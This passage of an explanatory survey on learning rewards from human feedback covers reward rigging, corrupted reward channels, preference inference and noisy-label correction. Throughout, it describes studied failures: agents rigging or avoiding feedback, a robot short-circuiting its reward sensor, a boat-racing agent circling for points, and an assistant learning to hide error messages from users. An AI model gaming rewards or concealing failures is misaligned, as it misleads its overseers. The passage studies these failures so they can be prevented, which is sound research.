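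Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues proved a partial converse, that any unriggable process has the same expected reward function, and so the same best policy, as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments. They also proved that relabelling the reward functions of any riggable process can produce one in which the agent knowingly accepts a worse result by the standard of every reward function it might learn. For example, suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions. A child who knows what each parent will say still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points is more than the 1 point available after asking the father.

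Everitt and Hutter's rule, like unriggability, keeps the expected posterior equal to the prior. Armstrong and colleagues show that this condition can be too weak when an agent keeps acting after learning its goal. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the colours, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

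Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the career example on a small grid. The agent starts between the parents, one square from the father and two from the mother, and can collect money (a reward of 10 for a banker) or a stethoscope (a reward of 1 for a doctor). Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. They compared a standard agent, which adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, with one that uses the answer the mother *would* give if asked, which they treated as correct.

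| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | True reward of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor"; agent knows this | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor"; agent knows this | Avoids both parents and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

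In the first case, the agent makes a trip to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second, it refuses to ask, because until it hears the word "doctor," it gives each career a weight of one half, and half of 10 is more than 1. The learner choosing between A and B would never refuse a free rating. This agent refuses because asking changes its goal instead of giving it information about a fixed one.

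The other agent illustrates a general counterfactual remedy. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour has a reason to write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if the instruction refers to what the person *would have* written if nobody had turned the agent on. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks. Someone has to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in a form the agent can use. And a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to get a great deal right in advance. That requirement is hard to reconcile with Carey's point that people need to be able to correct an agent because its designers will have made mistakes.

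Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning already avoids rigging, and Armstrong replied in the essay *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. Shah argues that the true reward is fixed before the game begins, and that the best policy maximises expected reward under the prior. An agent with a single consistent set of beliefs can't expect its posterior to move in a direction it has chosen, so it gains nothing by steering the evidence. For the same reason, the robot that takes its jammed receiver into account gains nothing from the jamming.

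Armstrong accepts this for a prior over facts beyond the agent's influence, but warns that many learning processes only appear to meet this condition. An agent that starts with even odds on "cake" and "death" and updates on whatever its programmer says appears to have such a prior, but it can still bully the programmer into saying "death". An agent can also reach a bad conclusion without rigging the learning process. Suppose a person would refuse heroin if asked, but would ask for more after being forced to take it. An agent that assumes people know their own reward has to find a reward function that explains both responses, and such a function makes forcing the drug on them the best policy.

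Shah agreed that this is a serious problem but attributed it to the prior and the update rule, not to steering. Armstrong also gives the example of a person who dislikes strawberries but would come to love them after trying them a few times. Most people would let a machine argue for strawberries but not force heroin on anyone, although in both cases the person ends up endorsing what they first refused. To treat the cases differently, the agent needs its designer to supply assumptions about which changes of mind count as evidence of what the person wants.

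## Separating the preference from the error in the report

The learner that compared outcomes A and B was given in advance that the person's errors averaged zero and had a variance of 4. Without that information, a learner has to infer both the preference and the errors from the same scores. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the person always gives 0.9 when the robot puts the toys in the box and 0.2 when it pushes them under the sofa. The person may prefer the box, or they may prefer the sofa and have misread the scale, giving low scores to what they like. A thousand more such scores would fit both explanations equally well.

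### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, built a formal model of this problem. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. A *corruption function* $C_s$ turns that true reward into the number the agent receives, the *observed reward*:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

Where the reports are accurate, $C_s$ returns the true reward unchanged. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state, $C_s$ returns 1 whatever the true reward is. In a real case, an agent playing a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, although it lost every race.

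The model doesn't distinguish between sources of error, so the corruption may come from a software bug, a deceived supervisor or a person's misjudgement. The error in a given state is the same on every visit, so it is bias rather than noise, and averaging doesn't remove it.

The agent knows that its world belongs to some set, but not which world in the set it is. Its *regret* in a world is how much less true reward it gets there than the best policy for that world would. Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its worst-case regret, its highest regret in any world in the set.

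### Every world has a mirror image

Their first theorem shows that if the set includes every possible reward function and every possible corruption function, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

To prove this, take any world and reverse both functions:

$$\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x)$$

The two reversals cancel out in the observed reward:

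$$C^-_s(\dot R^-(s)) = C_s\big(1 - (1 - \dot R(s))\big) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

The agent receives the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so if it earns $G$ over $t$ steps in the original world, it earns $t - G$ in the mirror world.

Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the original world. The policy that earns $m$ there is the best one in the mirror world, where it earns $t - m$. The agent's regret is $M - G$ in the original world and $(t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$ in the mirror world. These regrets sum to $M - m$ whatever the agent does, so at least one is $(M - m)/2$ or more. $M - m$ is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world. Choosing the world in which $M - m$ is largest completes the proof.

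The two explanations of the toy scores are mirror images of this kind. Over ten sessions, if the scores are accurate, always using the box earns 9 and always using the sofa earns 2. In the mirror world, the box earns 1 and the sofa earns 8. A robot that treats the scores as accurate and always uses the box has no regret in the first world and a regret of 7 in the second. A robot that uses each place five times has a regret of 3.5 in both. No robot can guarantee a regret below 3.5, and a robot that ignored the scores and tossed a coin would also average 3.5 in both worlds.

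Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, because if any error is possible, the observed reward has no connection to the true one. The result is mainly useful for showing how much a learner depends on its observation model. The formula $r = \theta + \varepsilon$ assumes that better outcomes get higher scores on average, and the Bradley-Terry model assumes that people choose the better option more than half the time. Each assumption excludes the mirror world before the learner sees any data. A Bayesian learner can instead give the mirror world a low prior probability, but no score can change the odds between the two worlds, since each score is equally likely in both. This ambiguity is worse than the one from potential-based shaping, where all the candidate rewards have the same best policy.

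### When only two states are corrupt

People don't make every possible kind of error, so Everitt and colleagues next added assumptions that make the task much easier. They assumed that designers have made some states *safe*, where the observed reward is certainly correct. Of the remaining *risky* states, at most $q$ are corrupt. The agent can reach any state and stay there indefinitely. Good states are also common, with at least half of the risky states worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth worth 0.9 or more, and so on.

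They compared an agent that maximises observed reward with one that follows the evidential reading and maximises expected true reward. They proved that whenever $q$ is 2 or more, some sets of worlds meet all these assumptions and still give both agents a long-run worst-case regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of risky states. The highest possible regret per step is 1.

The proof for the evidential agent again uses two worlds with identical reports. Suppose the robot can keep the living room in any of ten arrangements, which the person has scored 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The robot knows that at most two of the scores are wrong. With an ordinary prior, it settles on the arrangement that scored 1. But the person may have swapped the top and bottom scores, so that the arrangement that scored 1 is worth 0.1 and the one that scored 0.1 is worth 1. Only two scores are wrong,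 and good arrangements are just as common as before, so this world meets every assumption. In it, the robot keeps the room in the worst arrangement forever and loses 0.9 per session. With 100 arrangements, it would lose 0.99.

A different prior wouldn't protect the robot, because whichever arrangement it settles on, a similar pair of errors can make that arrangement the worst one. The only exceptions are priors so even that the robot never comes to prefer one arrangement.

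Everitt and colleagues conclude that using reward as evidence is "no magic bullet", because the agent doesn't know how the evidence relates to the true reward. But the theorem is about the worst case. If two errors fell on arrangements chosen at random from 100, the robot's favourite would usually be a good one. The worst case still matters because, as in the optimiser's curse, a search for high scores tends to find errors.

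They suggest a partial remedy that needs no extra data. A *quantilising* agent visits every state and then picks one at random from all those whose observed reward is above a threshold. With the best threshold, its regret per step in the long run is at most

$$1 - \big(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\big)^2,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. If two states out of 2,000 are corrupt, this comes to about 0.06, while the evidential agent's worst case is above 0.999. With two corrupt arrangements out of ten, the guarantee is only 0.69.

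In a simulation on a small grid, one corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and four others had a true reward of 0.9. A standard learning method stayed on the corrupt square and earned an average true reward of 0.01 per step. A quantilising agent, which chose at random among squares with an observed reward of at least 0.8, earned 0.77, though its results varied widely between runs. When only one square had a true reward of 0.9, the same agent earned 0.05. Random choice helps when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones, but it gives up some reward whenever the highest observed reward is correct.

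### Observing a state from somewhere else

The robot learns about the reward for showering only while it is in the shower, where its sensor fails. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about any state's reward only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues call feedback *decoupled* if the agent can also learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot could ask a person there whether it should stand in the shower.

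They illustrate the benefit with two states, each worth either 0 or 1. At most one state is corrupt, so any reports the agent receives while in that state may be wrong.

| Feedback | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | True rewards (state 1, state 2) that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

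At most one state can be corrupt. With ordinary feedback, the agent can therefore exclude only (1, 0), which would require both reports to be wrong. The true rewards could still be (1, 1) if state 1 is corrupt, or (0, 0) if state 2 is. With decoupled feedback, the agent gets the same two reports in both states, so it can exclude everything except (0, 1), because any other true rewards would mean that both states were corrupt.

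The general theorem requires that the agent can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. If two states may be corrupt, five observations are enough, because at least three of them are correct and form a majority. With four, two wrong observations could agree with each other and tie with the two correct ones. If the requirement holds, the agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time. The evidential agent's regret per step, which could be close to 1 in the earlier theorem, then falls to zero in the long run. The agent reasons the same way in both theorems, so the improvement comes from better data.

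Everitt and colleagues used this result to compare ways of teaching an agent. When the agent receives a careful human evaluation back in the laboratory, that counts as an observation from a safe state. Stories can describe almost any situation, and the agent can receive them in many places, so a majority vote may work. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a borderline case, because a person's action mostly gives information about states a few steps away.

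Everitt and colleagues give a counterexample to some researchers' claim that a cooperative agent is immune to corruption because it treats what it senses only as evidence. The example has two states. Whenever the agent is in the second state, it sees the person apparently trying to stay there. Either the person likes that state, or they prefer the first state and the agent's sensors misrepresent their action. Both explanations predict the same observations. If the agent considers corruption less likely, it stays in the second state, which may be the wrong one. This counterexample needs a more elaborate set-up than the shower example, so cooperative agents may still be less vulnerable than ordinary ones.

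These guarantees apply to errors that depend on where the agent is when it receives a report. Human misjudgement often depends on what the person is judging, so someone asked in the laboratory may make the same error as in the kitchen. A majority vote doesn't help when the raters share a bias such as anchoring. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably call for different assumptions. The proof also requires all the correct reports to agree exactly, so people's random inconsistency would have to be averaged out first.

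Just knowing which reports are unreliable can help. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyses two environments whose rewards differ only in a subset of situations where feedback is biased. If an oracle marks those situations, even without revealing the right answers, the learner can concentrate its questions there and use a majority vote to get close to the best result. In practice, somebody would have to know where people's judgement is poor, which may be easier than knowing how to correct it.

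### Preferences and irrationality

A score is one kind of behaviour, and the same problem arises for all behaviour. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) models a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The planner, which includes all the person's skills, habits and biases, turns the reward function into a policy, $p(R) = \pi$. An observer sees only $\pi$ and wants to know $R$.

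Observed behaviour doesn't exclude any reward function, even if the observer can predict everything the person will do. For any $R$, there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces the observed policy $\pi$, so $R$ fits the behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove a version of the half-regret theorem, which holds because a policy's value under $-R$ is the negative of its value under $R$, so no policy can do well under both.

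Suppose a person puts the toys in the box every evening, except when tired, when they shove them under the sofa. Several explanations fit, and a robot that adopted them would behave very differently:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses | What a robot with that goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Toys in the box | Well, except when tired | Put the toys in the box every evening |
| Toys anywhere but the box | Badly, except when tired | Keep the toys out of the box |
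| Nothing at all | By fixed habit | Anything |
| To do exactly what they do | Perfectly | Copy the person, including the lapses |

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a later version of the paper, that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation or a policy by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a planner and reward function fitting the behaviour needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to generate the policy, so no such explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.

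The explanations in the last two rows come close to that minimum. Given a program for the policy, a programmer needs only a line or two to add "and the person wants nothing" or "and the person gets 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else". The explanation in the second row negates both the planner and the reward function in the first. This takes only two minus signs, so the two explanations have nearly the same length. We therefore can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite by preferring simpler explanations.

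Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the reasonable explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify every bias precisely, including why anchors seem to affect prices for chocolate more than for wine. It also depends on judgements about what counts as rational, which differ between cultures and which people sometimes revise when a researcher argues with them.

This part of the argument is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture. A reasonable explanation may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, because the behaviour is complex too. The same reasoning would count against simplicity in physics, where someone could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens. Even without the conjecture, the argument about minus signs still shows that simplicity alone leaves the most important question open.

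### How much the learner has to assume

People constantly infer what others want and often agree about it. Mindermann and Armstrong take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient to infer people's preferences.

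Restricting the possible planners can make inference work. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss experiments by Owain Evans and colleagues with simulated people who walked around a grid looking for a restaurant. The learner considered only six planners: people who were noisily rational, people who gave in to nearby doughnuts without expecting to, and people who foresaw the temptation and planned around it, each either knowing or not knowing which restaurants were open. The learner inferred preferences fairly well, but none of its six planners deliberately chose the worst option. Even with so few planners, some behaviour could be explained by either strong random error or a failure to foresee temptation.

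Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested weaker assumptions. They trained a neural network to represent the planner, assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The planner and the reward could still be reversed together under this assumption, so they also assumed either that the learner knows the true reward in some tasks or that people are close to optimal. When they assumed people were close to optimal, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

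The test used simulated people on grids, with and without random errors. Some were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation. A robot then acted on the inferred rewards. On average, it earned 89.5% of the maximum when it was given the rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, and 86.4% when it was given none but started from an optimal planner. Without that starting point, it earned 2.6%. With the same kind of network, it earned 67.0% when behaviour was modelled as perfect and 79.7% when it was modelled as having random errors but no bias.

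These results support the view that modest assumptions can be enough, but learning the planner had a substantial drawback because the network only approximated good planning. When the simulated people made no random errors, an exact calculation that wrongly treated biased people as perfect did better than both learned planners for every bias. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for now, learners need some built-in knowledge of human biases. They also warn that people may use different shortcuts in different tasks, which would undermine the assumption of a single planner.

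Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny worst-case bias in the built-in model of the person can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions that they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so better models of people lead to better inferences.

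A bias can even be informative if the learner knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person would walk away from a hole whatever reward lay beyond it, so their behavior would not show which reward they preferred. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

### A few trusted labels

The task with known rewards and the safe state both let a learner check some reports against the truth. If these checks show how often each true reward produces each possible report, the learner can correct the remaining reports. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that an estimate of these probabilities is enough to construct an unbiased estimate of the true reward, and that standard learning methods can then find the best policy.

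Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, published in October 2026, apply this idea to reward models for chatbots. Their feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. For a response $x$, $\mu(x)$ is the probability that a truly good response gets a thumbs-down, and $\nu(x)$ is the probability that a truly bad one gets a thumbs-up. These error rates vary because some responses are harder to judge than others. The chance of a thumbs-up is

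$$P(\text{up} \mid x) = \big(1 - \mu(x) - \nu(x)\big)\,P(\text{good} \mid x) + \nu(x).$$

This is one equation with three unknowns. Suppose 62% of similar responses get a thumbs-up. That could mean that 62% are good and raters make no errors, that 80% are good and both error rates are 0.3, or that 20% are good and both error rates are 0.7. The third case is the mirror image of the second. Pan and colleagues exclude mirror images by assuming that $\mu + \nu$ is less than 1. They then use a small set of *clean* labels, which they treat as correct, to choose among the remaining explanations.

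Once the error rates are known, the correction is simple. Code a thumbs-up as $r = 1$ and a thumbs-down as $r = 0$, and replace each label with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}.$$

If $\mu$ is 0.3 and $\nu$ is 0.1, a thumbs-up becomes 1.5 and a thumbs-down becomes about −0.17. A truly good response gets a thumbs-up 70% of the time, so its corrected label averages 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, or 1. A truly bad one averages 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17, or 0. Each corrected label is still wrong, but the errors average to zero. The correction magnifies random variation when raters are nearly guessing. For example, if both error rates are 0.45, the corrected labels are 5.5 and −4.5.

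CleanRM learns the error rates by trial and adjustment:

1. A neural network guesses $\mu$ and $\nu$ for each response with a noisy label.
2. The formula turns the noisy labels into corrected ones.
3. The method compares the corrected data with the clean data by *optimal transport*, which finds the cheapest way to match two sets of points. Matching two responses costs more if their labels differ or if the responses themselves are dissimilar.
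4. The network changes its guesses to make the total cost smaller, and the process repeats.

The method then trains the reward model on the noisy data and corrects the loss, which is the penalty for a wrong prediction. If $\ell_1$ is the penalty when the right label is 1 and $\ell_0$ the penalty when it is 0, the corrected penalties for a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down are

$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0 - \nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

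Pan and colleagues prove that these equal the penalties from clean labels on average, provided that the error rates are right.

To test the method, they converted the scores in three public datasets to labels of good or bad, which they treated as the truth. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others at random, with a different probability for each response. They measured how well reward models predicted the true labels of new responses. In the table, 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average, and negative numbers mean worse than that. TrainRef is the strongest of 20 rival methods.

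| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Correction with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of the improvement over the single-rate correction must come from the separate error rates, since the two methods use the same corrected loss. CleanRM also had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, though some other methods had a lower average absolute error. On UltraFeedback, it still scored above 0.47 with a fifth as many clean labels and 20% of the other labels wrong.

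Better reward models also led to safer chatbots. The researchers trained two language models, tested them with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and had another language model judge the answers. On HarmBench, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers 66.5% of the time with the uncorrected reward model, 74.9% with TrainRef and 79.4% with CleanRM. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 52.2%, 66.7% and 69.6%.

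The labels had simulated errors, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles people's actual mistakes. It also covers only yes-or-no feedback on single responses, not the comparisons that developers usually collect. Everitt and colleagues require a trusted observation, or a reliable majority, for every state, but CleanRM has clean labels for only a few responses. It has to assume that the error rates estimated from those labels also apply to similar responses that nobody has checked.

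For preferences, the hardest part is getting the clean labels. Pan and colleagues suggest expert audits or repeated labelling, but repetition removes only errors that vary from one occasion to the next. In their experiment, the "truth" for UltraFeedback was a set of scores from GPT-4, an older language model. In one of their examples, one response offers practical help and another offers sympathy, and they count a rater who chooses sympathy as mistaken if the true preference is for practical help. The method can estimate how often raters depart from the clean labels, but whoever supplies those labels decides which answers count as mistakes.

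## Errors that more feedback does not remove

For a household with no source of trusted labels, enough ordinary ratings would do instead if their errors cancelled. Suppose instead that everyone who rates the robot's work adds 2 points to any room that looks tidy. The robot pushes the toys under the sofa and leaves a room worth 5, and the ratings average 7. The learner is the same one that compared outcomes A and B, with a prior mean of 5, a prior variance of 4 and a noise variance of 4.

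| Ratings, averaging 7 | Learner's estimate | Standard deviation of its posterior | Distance from the estimate to the truth, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 1.41 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 0.89 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 6.98 | 0.20 | 10 |

As ratings accumulate, the learner becomes both more wrong and more confident. A learner that just averages $n$ ratings with a shared bias $b$ has an expected squared error of

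$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Here that is 8 for one rating and 4.04 for 100, and it never falls below 4.

Comparisons don't remove this error either. They cancel a rater's general generosity, but not the bonus for tidiness, which applies to only one of the two options. Suppose the alternative is a room worth 6, with the toys in the box and a crumpled rug. Under the Bradley-Terry model with $\sigma$ at 1, unbiased people would choose this better room 73% of the time, but with the bonus they choose it 27% of the time.

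A learner that knew about the bonus could subtract it, but no learner can tell from the ratings alone whether the 2 points are a mistake or reflect a real preference for tidy-looking rooms.

### When raters see only part of what happened

Raters can easily come to share an error when nobody shows them the whole outcome. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this case for RLHF. In their model, a rater who sees an observation $o$ forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about which sequence of states $s$ lies behind it. The rater then values the observation at the average return under that belief:

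$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

Here $G(s)$ is the true return. The rater's choice between two observations follows the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to these averages. A standard learner assumes that the rater saw everything. If each sequence of states always produces the same observation, this learner will learn $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, from unlimited comparisons, and training will then reward an agent for how good its work looks to the rater.

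One example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose, using invented values for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −2, a failure with a hidden error −6, and not trying 0. If the installation works half the time, trying is worth 2 on average when the assistant leaves errors visible and 0 when it hides them.

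A user who finds nothing in the log can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If the user thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, the empty log seems to be worth −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to be worth (6 − 0.6)/2 = 2.7, so the assistant learns to hide them. It would learn to show them only if users thought the chance of a hidden failure was above one third.

Lang and colleagues call this failure *deceptive inflation*. The agent's apparent return is higher than that of the truly best policy, and raters overestimate the agent's return by more on average. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive.

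The other failure is *overjustification*, where an agent accepts a lower true return so that raters will underestimate that return less. For example, if an installer logs nothing when it succeeds, a suspicious user may conclude from the empty log that the assistant skipped the job. The assistant then learns to produce a long log that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, when 15 minutes would have left time to plan the next steps.

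Suppose the policy with the highest apparent return and the policy with the highest true return are each suboptimal by the other's standard. Then at least one of two failures must occur. Compared with the truly best policy, the best-looking one must increase the average overestimate of return, reduce the average underestimate, or both. This follows because, for any policy, apparent return minus true return equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Switching from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent return and lowers true return, so this difference grows.

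A learner with a correct model of what raters see and believe can often do better than a standard learner. Lang and colleagues compared the two using simulated raters and four versions of the software tasks. The standard learner settled on a suboptimal policy in all four. The learner with the belief model found the best policy in three, but in the fourth its policy still hid errors.

A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. Ratings of that log reveal only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. A return function fits every rating even if it gives a huge value to success with messages off, as long as it gives success with messages on a value low enough to keep the average the same. These return functions have different best policies, unlike rewards that differ only by potential-based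 shaping. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted a similar ambiguity in that case.

### Modelling what raters believe

A person cannot realistically hold probabilities over every possible sequence of states, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched video of a simulated hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when it was only in front of it. A learner that interprets their approval as a response to what the hand actually did will reward hovering in front of the ball. Given the evaluators' beliefs, it can attribute the approval to grasping instead.

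Formally, the true return is a weighted sum of the features a trajectory has, and the rating is the same weighted sum over the features the evaluator believes it has. The learner has to infer the weights from the ratings. In one example, people evaluating computer code miss a security vulnerability in one block. If they never notice any vulnerabilities, their ratings don't depend on how much they dislike vulnerabilities, so a learner could even infer that they like them.

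Adding one block with a vulnerability that the evaluators notice resolves the uncertainty about the vulnerability's weight. Suppose they score an apparently clean, valid block at 4 and a valid block with a visible vulnerability at −6. A vulnerability must then be worth −10. If the first block also contains one, the learner can revise that block's value from 4 to −6, although the evaluators still haven't seen the problem. The added rating helps because it is a new kind of feedback, whereas a thousand more ratings of blocks whose flaws nobody noticed would have left the weight just as uncertain.

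To make this correction, the learner must know which features are present and which ones people think are present. In the living room example, it has to learn from something other than the ratings that there are toys under the sofa and that the raters don't know about them. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by proving that the learner can use a different belief model from the true one, as long as that model can represent every combination of true returns and ratings that the true model can, and leaves no ambiguity of its own.

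They suggest building such a substitute from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model whose internal representations may already contain the features people care about. They see some hope in research on sparse autoencoders, which translate those representations into concepts people can interpret. Their work is theoretical, so it doesn't establish that a foundation model's features would match people's beliefs well enough.

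### When a difference is hard to notice

People can also have everything in front of them and still overlook what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes the choice between two options by its log odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing the first divided by the chance of choosing the second:

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the person would find after careful thought, and $\beta$ measures how strongly that difference affects the choice. The *default* $\eta$ covers influences unrelated to the difference, such as the order of the options. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model is the case where $\eta$ is zero and $\beta$ is the same for every pair.

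Suppose two rooms differ in value by 0.4 and the difference is easy to see, so $\beta$ is 1. People choose the better room about 60% of the time. Now suppose two other rooms differ by 8 because the robot has left a frayed cable in one of them, but the cable is behind the television and hard to see, so $\beta$ is only 0.05. The log odds are again 0.4, so people choose the better room just as often. A standard reward model treats the two rooms in each pair as nearly equal in value, which could be dangerous when one of them has a frayed cable.

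The bonus for tidy-looking rooms is a kind of default. If each option $i$ has a fixed superficial appeal $b_i$, and people pay equal attention to every pair, the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices perfectly with a reward of $\beta R_i + b_i$, where $R_i$ is the true reward. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether the learned reward includes the bonus.

Uneven attention can be harmful even without defaults. Xing gives an example with three options, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. For instance, suppose the robot removes some mould from behind the wardrobe in room A, clears the coffee table in room B and leaves room C untouched. People easily notice the cleared table but rarely look behind the wardrobe.

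| Pair | True difference | $\beta$ | How often people choose the better room | What the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and the log odds of a vote are 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 0.4 for A over C. The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair comes up equally often, the Bradley-Terry model fits rewards of about 0.98 to A, 1.11 to B and 0 to C, so it ranks B first. The model requires the first two log odds to add up to the third, but here they add up to 2.4 rather than 0.4. The best fit puts B above A because B beats C by a much larger margin than A does. Unlimited votes in the same proportions would give the same wrong ranking.

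Following the majority for each pair would give the right order in this example, but it wouldn't show how much better A is. Xing proves that once defaults are possible, any set of rewards can explain any set of choice frequencies, given suitable values of $\eta$, so even the order can't be recovered.

Low attention also makes each answer less informative. Suppose there are no defaults, and the learner knows $\beta$ and knows that one of two options is better by $\delta$, but not which one. To keep the probability of picking the wrong one at or below $\alpha$, it needs at least

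$$n \ge \frac{4(1 - 2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2 \delta^2}$$

answers. For the frayed cable, where $\delta$ is 8 and $\beta$ is 0.05, an error rate of 5% takes at least 21 answers. If $\beta$ falls to 0.01, it takes more than 500, and if $\beta$ is zero, no number is enough.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 chatbots. Xing measured how much of the variation in the log odds was cyclic, like the mismatch among A, B and C, which single scores for each chatbot could not produce. The cyclic share was 4.2%. In simulations where the Bradley-Terry model was true, the share averaged 2.5% by chance, and only 0.8% of simulations reached 4.2%.

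These votes are evidence against giving each chatbot a single score, but only weak evidence about attention. They combine many people and prompts, and groups that want different things can produce cycles even if nobody overlooks anything. The misfit was also tiny, about 0.003 bits per comparison, and it was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The data show no sign of a reversal as stark as the one in the three-room example.

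Xing also analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A given difference in closeness affected the choices of the most sensitive person six times as strongly as those of the least sensitive. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore carried some information about the size of the difference (0.035 bits per choice), while a single choice carried almost none.

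Xing recommends recording response times so that developers can tell close pairs from pairs with a hidden difference. The experiment only partly supports this, because the differences between the bars were all visible. Someone who never thinks to look behind the television may answer quickly and confidently, and developers might then mistake a serious oversight for an easy decision.

### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

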